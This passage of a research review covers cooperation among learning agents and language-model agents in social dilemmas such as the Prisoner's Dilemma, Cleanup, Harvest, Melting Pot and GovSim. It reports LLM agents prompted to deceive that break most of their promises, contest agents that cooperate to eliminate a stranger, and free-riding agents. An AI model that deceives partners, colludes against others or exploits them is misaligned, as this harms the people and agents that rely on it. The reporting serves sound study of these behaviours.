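DUOS did not learn to shape its partner in the Coin Game, where its rule amounted to ordinary learning. Lee and colleagues suggest the form of the rule was too restrictive there because it could only rescale an ordinary update. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports a similar gap between simple and richer games. Its agents try to change what their partners believe. This improved behaviour in controlled games, but results in games with hidden roles depended heavily on how well the agents estimated value.

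### Larger groups and partial views

The strongest evidence from a larger game comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An agent's advantage $A_t$ at step $t$ is how much better the actions taken then are for it than its average prospects in that state. For agent 1 with partner 2, the method replaces the advantage in an ordinary policy update with

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

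where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the agent becomes more likely to take actions that help its partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the agent becomes less likely to help.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the sum of past advantages is 2, the action's adjusted advantage is 0.8, so the agent learns to take it more often. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.8.

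Agents with this rule learned something close to tit-for-tat in 16-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. They also cooperated with each other and resisted a constant defector in a Coin Game, for which the paper gives a penalty of 3 instead of 2, and in a negotiation game over how to divide items. The method doesn't need the partner's parameters, but it needs the partner's rewards to estimate $A^2$. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public so that their method would have no unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

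They then applied it to Commons Harvest, with seven agents that each saw only part of the map. The test groups had five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. The method scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a well-trained selfish one scores about 1. No other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 is from the best of ten trained agents, chosen according to the rules of a contest, so a typical training run may do worse.

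Advantage alignment also failed Lee and colleagues' reproduction checks, and they excluded it from their tournament. The failure doesn't directly contradict the Harvest result, because their study used only two-player games, but it makes independent replication more important. Duque and colleagues proved that the method's extra term is zero at any equilibrium. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away from it before they settle there. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has since applied the method to language models.

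Adding more shapers does not always help a larger group. *Leading the Pack* (2023) found that total reward in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma was highest when about a third of the agents were shapers, and fell when there were more. In the Stag Hunt and a common-resource game, where most players had to cooperate, additional shapers did not raise the total. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a method based on reputation and gossip did significantly better than LOLA in a ten-agent game of giving. An agent that uses reputations can respond to one partner at a time, whereas a LOLA agent has to work out how its policy will affect the learning of all the others.

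### Encouraging cooperation without modelling learning

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-player method in which an agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action it could take, but not how the partner will learn. The agent then estimates the partner's payoff by putting itself in the partner's position and applying its own value estimates. It multiplies that estimate by a weight and adds the result to the value of its own action.

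In a single round of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with the partner's move held fixed, cooperating becomes the better choice when the weight is above one third. Sharing rewards has the same threshold, but here the agent never sees its partner's reward. To avoid exploitation, the agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the estimate, and switches to that policy when the partner stops cooperating. According to Morri and colleagues, one such agent could induce ordinary learners to cooperate. They tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, CleanUp-lite and a game in which two travellers claim compensation. The method needs the full state and the partner's actions, and its estimates make sense only if both players face similar incentives.

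The status-quo loss requires even less knowledge of the partner. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent calculate the reward it would get if both players repeated their last moves for $\kappa$ more steps, with $\kappa$ drawn at random from 1 to 10. The imagined return is

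$$\hat R_t = \frac{1-\gamma^{\kappa}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{t-1} + \gamma^{\kappa}R_t,$$

where $r_{t-1}$ is the last reward and $R_t$ the actual return from step $t$ on. The agent learns from both the real and the imagined returns.

The idea is that an exploited agent expects the exploitation to continue and quickly starts defecting. Exploitation then never lasts, so the agents mostly compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and learn to prefer cooperation. But the exploiter also expects the exploitation to continue, which makes exploiting look better to it. With the standard payoffs, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\kappa = 10$, ten more rounds of exploiting a cooperator are worth 33.5, compared with 25.1 for ten more rounds of mutual cooperation. The argument therefore depends on victims starting to defect faster than exploiters learn to exploit.

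Over 20 runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs trained with the status-quo loss averaged a reward of −1.0, compared with −1.2 for LOLA pairs and −2.0 for ordinary learners. In the Coin Game, the status-quo agents picked up almost only coins of their own colour. The comparison with LOLA in that game is uneven, however, because the status-quo agents only had to choose between a cooperative and a selfish policy rather than learn cooperation from individual moves. A separate program had already extracted both policies from random play, using both agents' rewards.

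The difference from opponent shaping is clearer with a fixed partner. Badjatiya and colleagues found that a status-quo agent learned to defect against a partner that always defected, which protected it, but also against one that always cooperated. The status-quo loss helps two agents with the same learning method settle on cooperation, but it gives neither agent a reason to reward a partner for cooperating.

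## How can one tell whether limited sight, rather than bad incentives, caused a breakdown?

Agents in Gathering, the commons game, Cleanup and Harvest have a narrow view and often fail to cooperate, but the original experiments don't show that the narrow view caused the failures, because none of them varied it. Leibo and colleagues used one window size for Gathering and Wolfpack, and varied the scarcity of apples, the rewards and the learners' settings. Perolat and colleagues also kept one window size while they changed the map and the use of the beam. Hughes and colleagues used the same 15-by-15 view throughout, although their inequity-averse agents also saw everyone's smoothed rewards.

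Two later results for Clean Up point towards incentives as the cause. Mohamed and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents failed even when they could see the whole map, and those in *SocialJax* did well with a narrow view once they shared the group's reward. A narrow view is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. But these results come from different versions of the game, and they don't show how much a wider view would have helped. Weng and Lee, Barfuss and Mann, and Leung and colleagues varied what agents could observe, but not whether the agents' interests conflicted.

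### Four versions of one game

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same learners in four versions of one game. Agents would see either a small window or the whole map, and receive either their own reward or an equal share of the group's. The table gives invented results, as the percentage of training runs that end with the group cooperating:

| Pattern | Narrow view, own reward | Full view, own reward | Narrow view, shared reward | Full view, shared reward | Likely obstacle |
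|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 85 | 90 | Incentives |
| B | 10 | 85 | 15 | 90 | Limited view |
| C | 10 | 15 | 20 | 90 | Either problem is enough |
| D | 10 | 80 | 85 | 90 | Only both together |
| E | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Something else |
| F | 50 | 10 | 85 | 90 | Incentives, made worse by a full view |

In pattern C, a researcher who tested a wider view only with individual rewards would see cooperation rise from 10 to 15 per cent and wrongly conclude that sight matters little, although agents with shared rewards cooperate far more when they see the whole map. In pattern D, either a wider view or shared rewards solves the problem, so it makes little sense to ask whether limited sight or bad incentives was the real cause. Pattern E suggests a problem with exploration or the learning method. Pattern F could occur if ignorance helps, as it did for Barfuss and Mann's agents when neither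 could tell which game they were playing.

To distinguish these patterns, researchers need to compare the effect of a full view under the two reward schemes. In pattern C, a full view adds 70 points with shared rewards and 5 with individual rewards, a difference of 65. With $n$ independent runs of each version, the standard error of that difference can be as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 32 points for ten runs and 10 points for a hundred. In the worst case, researchers could barely detect even this large difference with ten runs. Seven agents that train together count as one run because they learn from one another.

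The choice of outcome measure also matters. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) compared partial and full views in tasks where agents had a common goal. A planner built on the language model Llama 70B completed 76.9 per cent of tasks with either view, but needed 3,041 simulation steps with the partial view and 1,742 with the full one. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, though the figures come from single runs.

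### What else changes with the view or the reward

A full view can change which behaviour is worthwhile even if the rewards stay the same, because agents that see each other's actions can retaliate. Pattern B could therefore mean that agents needed to see either the resource or each other. Two more versions would help distinguish these explanations, one that shows the whole resource but hides distant agents, and one that does the reverse.

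Sharing rewards also gives agents information during training, because an agent at the river then learns when the others find apples. In all four versions, researchers could therefore show every agent the group's total reward. Sharing only as much reward as cooperation requires, instead of splitting it equally, would make it easier for agents to learn what their own actions achieve.

### Controls

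A lone agent has no conflict of interest, so if it fails with a narrow view, its view or learning method is probably inadequate. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent learned to harvest sustainably on a small map. They designed their large map so that one agent couldn't strip it, so success there would have shown little. In Cleanup, the river would need to fill with waste more slowly for a lone agent, because its usual rate is meant for five.

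If adding memory to the agents' networks restores cooperation under a narrow view, the agents may have needed to remember parts of the map they had already seen. But memory also lets agents retaliate, so researchers should also test it with shared rewards, where an improvement can't come from a better defence against selfish partners.

Training has to continue until behaviour settles in every version. If Perolat and colleagues had stopped during the tragedy phase, they would have missed the later recovery. A full view also gives the network more to process, which may slow its learning.

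Finally, a larger input might change learning even if the added content is useless. To test this, a control group could receive the larger view, with everything outside the normal window taken from another episode. If these agents improve as much as agents with the real view, the improvement doesn't come from seeing more of the world. The replacement content should be chosen separately for each agent, because Danassis and colleagues found that a meaningless counter helped agents coordinate when they all saw it.

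### Do cooperative benchmarks require memory?

A benchmark can hide information that agents don't need to do well. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested for this in 37 scenarios from seven widely used sets of cooperative tasks. They trained networks with and without memory, using both independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO that evaluates agents centrally during training. They ran each combination ten times and gave each agent its own network.

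They first compared the team's reward with and without memory. They then used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to see what the agents' actions depended on. Their measure of dependence on history is

$$\frac{I(\text{history};\,\text{action} \mid \text{current observation})}{H(\text{action} \mid \text{current observation})}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about an agent's action that remains once its current observation is known, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the agent's history removes. For an agent that alternates between actions, as in Barfuss and Mann's two-state task, the ratio is 1 because the last action fully determines the next one.

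| Question | Scenarios with a positive result |
|---|---|
| Does memory significantly improve the team's reward, and do agents use it? | 16 of 37 |
| Do actions depend on history? | 37 of 37 |
| Does one agent's private information help predict another's action? | 26 of 37 |
| Are simultaneous actions linked beyond what current observations explain? | 24 of 37 |
| Does one agent's past help predict another's later actions? | 30 of 37 |

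Agents depended on their history in every scenario, but memory improved their reward in fewer than half. Both can be true because an agent that alternates between two equally good routes depends on its history without earning more reward from it.

The information measures are weaker evidence than the reward comparison. For each measure, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the agents' actions within episodes and counted a result as positive if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value. A measure that contained only noise would pass about half the time. They also took the highest value across agents and training methods, which could make chance results more common. The measures also can't establish influence, because two agents that follow the same schedule can have linked actions without affecting each other.

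If memory doesn't improve reward, either the task doesn't require it or the agents failed to learn to use it, and the reward comparison can't distinguish the two. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant gain in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, to a failure to learn. A similar ambiguity arises in the kitchen game Overcooked. In the original version, which hides nothing, private information helped predict a partner's actions in one of five layouts. In a later version that deliberately hides information, it did so in nine of eleven, yet memory brought no significant gain in any of them.

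All these benchmarks have shared rewards, so they test only half of the four-version design. A benchmark that doesn't require memory with shared rewards may require it when interests conflict. Suppose two agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and each receives the sum of both payoffs. Each earns 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is always better and memory adds nothing. If each agent receives only its own payoff, a memoryless agent does best by defecting, but agents that remember one round can sustain cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift.

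### Why cooperation can vanish with newcomers

Agents that learned together may also depend on one another's habits. Suppose one pair of agents learns to cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma and another learns tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds with its usual partner, each agent earns 30 points. Against a constant defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the unconditional cooperator earns 0. If neither pair encountered defection during training, this difference would not show in their training scores.

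A newcomer can also disrupt cooperation without being selfish. If agents take turns fishing, some on odd-numbered turns and others on even-numbered turns, one may meet a partner from another group that fishes on the same turns. Division of labour causes a similar problem. In a five-agent group, two members might always clean the river while three only eat apples. If a new group consists of five copies of one randomly chosen member, there is a three-in-five chance that nobody cleans. The agents can see the same things and receive the same rewards as in training, but the group no longer has the mix of behaviour that made it work.

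Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of tests for these problems. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, stop their learning, and test them in the same game with unfamiliar agents. The first version of Melting Pot has 21 games for 2 to 16 players and more than 80 test scenarios, of three kinds:

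- In resident scenarios, the trained agents form the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers.
- In visitor scenarios, they form the minority and have to adapt to the habits of an established group.
- In universalisation scenarios, copies of one trained agent fill every position.

The unfamiliar agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, but to behave in particular ways. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning.

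Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps with three learning methods, using either individual or shared rewards. On average, agents trained with shared rewards did worse in the test scenarios. In a Stag Hunt and another coordination game, two of the methods reached similar training scores with either reward, but the agents with shared rewards performed closer to random when they met newcomers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

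The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random. Protection against exploitation therefore isn't enough if agents never learn to cooperate. Even selfish agents that Leibo and colleagues trained directly in the test scenarios did not always achieve the highest scores in Clean Up and open Harvest, so unfamiliar partners were not the only obstacle.

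Every agent had the same 11-by-11 view, so these results don't show whether wider sight would help agents deal with newcomers. Researchers could test this by pairing agents from all four versions of a game with the same unfamiliar partners. A narrow view might do no harm while a group stays together but prevent its members from recognising a newcomer's strategy. More varied training partners might also help, though Du and colleagues call providing enough variety a core challenge.

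### The Melting Pot contest

According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), researchers who don't measure generalisation may mistake agents' increasing adaptation to one another for progress. A 2023 contest showed that agents can also do well with unfamiliar partners without cooperating with them. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios across four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

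The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, including rules for telling its own agents from strangers. The contest scored only the submitted agents' rewards, and high-scoring entries often left the strangers with poor results. In one recorded episode, two submitted agents cooperated to eliminate the only stranger and then shared the territory, so their high score came partly from harming the stranger. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others.

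Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later analysed which abilities the scores reflected. They labelled scenarios by seven demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, then estimated each entry's chance of success when a demand was present and a base chance for when it was absent. Higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The researchers conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed.

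However, that link between rank and base chance is partly built into the model. The model multiplies the chances for all seven demands, so it predicts a score of $\rho^7$ for a scenario with none of them, where $\rho$ is the base chance. A score of 0.48 implies a base chance of 0.90, and a score of 0.70 implies 0.95. Many demands occur in only a few scenarios, so an entry with a high average score will tend to have a high base chance anyway. The strangers' low rewards and the recorded episodes are better evidence that some winning agents did not cooperate.

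Trivedi and colleagues recommend measuring how submitted agents affect unfamiliar partners, as well as the rewards the submitted agents earn. The next contest moved from grid games to Concordia, a simulated world in natural language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tested language-model agents there with unfamiliar partners.

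## Do the findings carry over to agents built on language models?

The agents in the Concordia contest run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Researchers put a model into a game by writing a prompt with the rules, the history so far and the possible actions, then taking the agent's move from the model's reply.

Researchers studying language-model agents have reused much from earlier experiments, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, shared resources, optional sanctions and the outcome measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced for the commons game. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), for example, uses the same kinds of measures to score policies that a language model writes for a ten-agent version of Cleanup and a game like Gathering.

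Agents built on language models are very different from Q-learners. A Q-learner starts with no information about the game, whereas a language model's training text includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model can also talk to its partner. In most of these experiments the network stays fixed during play, so an agent changes its behaviour only because its prompt contains a longer history or notes it wrote earlier. The earlier findings about learning rates and exploration therefore don't apply directly, but those about payoffs, errors and retaliation should still apply, because they depend on how players respond to each other and not on how they learned to.

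### Repeated games

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three early models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, tended to cooperate more than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 played more harshly. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt said so. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got 0.

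GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated, although it could have earned 100 points instead of 80 by defecting. But when a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again, just as GRIM would. It earned 90 points this way, and would have earned 72 if it had cooperated in every round. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again.

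Later models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a human average of about 37 per cent in one-shot games. Between generations, it rose from 8 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time.

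Some of these gaps may come from the study's design. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, usually for one game each, while the other 16 also played each other. A model that answers defection with defection will score lower if it meets more defectors. This might explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and more capable models, but it can't explain the result for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

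How the models respond to a partner's last move is more informative than the averages:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first two are conditional cooperators, but neither forgives much. In a long game, two players following the Claude rates would end up cooperating in about 38 per cent of rounds, because each stray defection provokes others. Forgiving a third of defections would raise that to about 82 per cent. Two players following the Gemini rates would cooperate in about 2 per cent of rounds.

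When agents know which round is last, they can defect in it without retaliation, a problem that most reward-trained agents in this literature did not face. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed towards the end of ten-round games among three agents. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of rounds up to the ninth and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the end. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a player with the cooperation rates in the table would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in any round if about 60 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in the round before.

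### Mistakes, messages and delays

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had two agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program flipped each agent's chosen move with probability 0.1, so an agent couldn't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. In one of the two conditions, the agents could send each other a free message after every round.

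In one silent game, for example, both agents cooperated until one defected in round 6, calling it a way to probe the other's strategy. Each then copied the other's previous move, as tit-for-tat players do, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The first defection had the same effect as exploration by a Q-learner, although the agent chose it deliberately.

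Messages helped ordinary agents return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, raising the chance from 9 per cent to 22 per cent. An agent whose move had gone wrong could say so and announce what it would do next. This is similar to Wu and Axelrod's contrition, which works only if the players know who made the mistake.

That depends on honesty, and the experiment also included agents with instructions to deceive. They broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma their partners could respond by defecting. In a four-player game like Cleanup, they could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from one member, and talking made exploitation much worse:

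| Group | Messages | Newcomer's payoff per round | Payoff to each of the three others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver among benevolent agents | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Deceiver among benevolent agents | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral agent among benevolent agents | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| Neutral agent among benevolent agents | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |

The group with a deceiver earned more total reward when its agents could talk, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have counted the messages as a success. In the group without a deceiver, messages protected the benevolent agents but lowered total reward, because the agents coordinated on cleaning too much and left apples uneaten.

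A classifier using the deceivers' written reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises they meant to keep, while one using the network's internal activity separated sincere from insincere promises perfectly. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, though, so the perfect score is based on few sincere examples. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one small model.

False reports can also do harm when agents want to coordinate. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) sets up a repeated Stag Hunt in which some agents' publicly reported moves are false. Reports that make cooperation look rarer give an agent less reason to hunt the stag. According to the paper, a model could respond this way without keeping an internal estimate of how many others will cooperate.

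When responses are delayed, an agent's move can harm its partner before the partner can counter it. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent could change its move once a second for 60 seconds, but a change took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a delay. The prompt disclosed the delay and instructed each agent to maximise its own reward.

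With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, mutual cooperation fell substantially and exploitation rose. A defector gains 2 points a second until its partner's retaliation arrives, so a 5-second delay gives it 10 points. One agent took the absence of retaliation as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected. The same mechanism operates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where retaliation deters defection less the later it comes.

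With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, however, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that the agents retaliate against each other more slowly, so fewer long feuds develop. The short trials may have exaggerated this effect. With a 20-second delay, an agent's first change of move takes effect after about 20 seconds and the first response to it after about 40, so a feud would hardly have begun when the researchers started measuring at about 40 seconds. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, and their prompts gave them an agreeable, careless and anxious personality. Longer trials with agents given more neutral prompts would be a better test.

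### How much of the past an agent sees

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, varied what agents knew about strangers. Twelve agents played a donor game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could not repay a partner directly. A donor saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

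On average, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running on GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it did not grow reliably. When the researchers shortened the chain of information from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and stopped growing among the Gemini agents. With one step, a donor can see that an agent gave little, but not whether the recipient had itself been stingy. Leung and colleagues' Q-learners faced the same ambiguity because they remembered only an agent's last move.

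Initial donations also mattered. The Claude groups that began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent became cooperative, while those that began at 44 and 47 per cent did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, as in the sanctioning model, where the same rules led to either full cooperation or none. Five runs are too few to establish that there is one.

Their results also don't show that selection caused the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the models may drift in those directions whenever they rewrite a strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a control condition without selection.

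*The Memory Curse* (2026) let language-model players see between 0 and 80 past rounds in four repeated dilemmas and reports that longer recall weakens their intent to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites, by contrast, found more cooperation among Q-learners with longer histories. Longer recall may reduce cooperation between language models because a longer record is more likely to contain a reason for distrust. If a partner slips in 1 per cent of rounds, a three-round record has about a 3 per cent chance of containing a slip, and an 80-round record about 55 per cent. A Q-learner can learn to ignore an old slip, while a language model without further training has to work out from the text that the slip no longer matters.

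### Sharing a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a renewable resource. In one version, the resource is a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, the five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely.

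One extra ton is enough to empty the lake unless someone later takes less. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and every other catch is 10 tons. The stock at the start of each month is then 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the group empties the lake in the seventh month.

Most of the 2024 models did far worse than that. Many took everything in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tons out of a possible 120. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. The agents could see the stock, so a collapse does not require a hidden state.

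Poor cooperation only partly explains these early failures. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest outside the group, even the best picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Skill at choosing a sustainable harvest also predicted most of the differences in how long the resource survived. An agent that can't work out the safe catch may destroy the lake without trying to exploit the others. Similarly, a Q-learner early in training spares apples because it can't find them.

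Piatti and colleagues extended the agents' survival by four months on average by reminding them what would happen if everyone took too much. They based the reminder on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also included the exact sustainable amount, so it could have helped simply because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

Among the four models whose groups had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk. In most conversations they had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the conversation period is also when agents hear what the others harvested, so removing it may have hidden their partners' actions as well as their promises. The paper's version of GovSim separates the two by dropping the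 conversation and the reminder but still listing everyone's past harvests.

The group was also vulnerable to a greedy newcomer. When one joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the number of runs that survived fell from eight to five out of 15 (53 to 33 per cent). That drop could be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, which agents in Harvest can't do.

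### Current models in Cleanup and Harvest

The closest match to the games of 2017 and 2018 is *OpenSocialJax*, in which Guo and colleagues put eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, into new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Each of the five agents in a game saw an area of 11 by 11 squares and could not send messages. The agents had to discover hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste or how fast apples of each colour grow back. They played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and kept notes from one trial to the next.

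In Cleanup, most models improved after the first trial, and then, for nearly every model, the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. The researchers measured this as $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all cleaning. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does all the cleaning.

A fall in this number could mean that agents were dividing the work sensibly. That seems to be what happened in teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, which kept total cleaning and rewards high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned lower rewards, which is free-riding. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agents saw only their own rewards, so they could credit a good trial to their harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made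 it possible. Agents trained with reinforcement learning in Cleanup have the same trouble learning that apples depend on a clean river.

In Harvest, most teams stripped the orchard early in every trial and earned little more than a simple program that ate every apple it could reach. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should wait for apples to grow back, and their orchards lasted much longer, especially in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents noted that holding back didn't benefit them because the others would take the apples. So cooperation appeared and then weakened, whereas the learners in Perolat and colleagues' study never showed restraint.

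Guo and colleagues also formed teams of five different models. In Cleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning after noting that another agent never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but its Claude agent earned far less than Claude agents did in that team. In Harvest, the Claude agent stopped limiting how many apples it picked, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams.

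The payoffs explain the difference. One busy cleaner could keep this river clean enough to benefit the group whatever the others did, whereas a single restrained harvester only left more apples for the other four. The minimum viable coalition was therefore one agent in the cleaning game and much larger in the harvesting game. Each model played only three sets of rules per game, so the contrast between the games is better supported than the ranking of the models.

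### Sanctions and reasoning

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give up some of their own payoff to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributed token adds 1.6 to the group's payoff but returns only 0.23 to its contributor. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to add one token to another agent's total or remove three from it.

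Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others:

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
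| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The paper concludes that better reasoning can make cooperation worse, but the table supports this less clearly than the title suggests. Reasoning models differ from the others in more than reasoning, and when the researchers had the same model, o3-mini, reason harder, its average contribution went up. The high-effort result comes from a single run in which some agents contributed a lot and others almost nothing. The results do show that models good at working out their own best move may find the selfish one. These are all older models now, and the four capable Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, so capability alone doesn't imply free-riding.

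Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people mostly punished. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, so rewarding leaves the group with more tokens. It also avoids the feuds that mistaken punishment can start. But when agents rely on rewards alone, an agent that can do without them loses nothing by free-riding.

Vallinder and Hughes added punishment to the donor game by letting donors spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14 per cent of encounters, and its groups ended up poorer than groups without the option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups tended to end up richer with the option, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. Either the option to punish changed how those agents played, or the improvement was chance.

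### Training language models on reward

An experiment that only prompts a model can't show how further training in a dilemma would change it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, both from 2025, went beyond prompting and applied opponent shaping to language models, including its use to exploit other agents.

A language model that adjusts to the history in its prompt may be exploitable in the same way as the adaptive agents of Weis and colleagues, which a new learner was able to extort. The experiments described here did not test for this.

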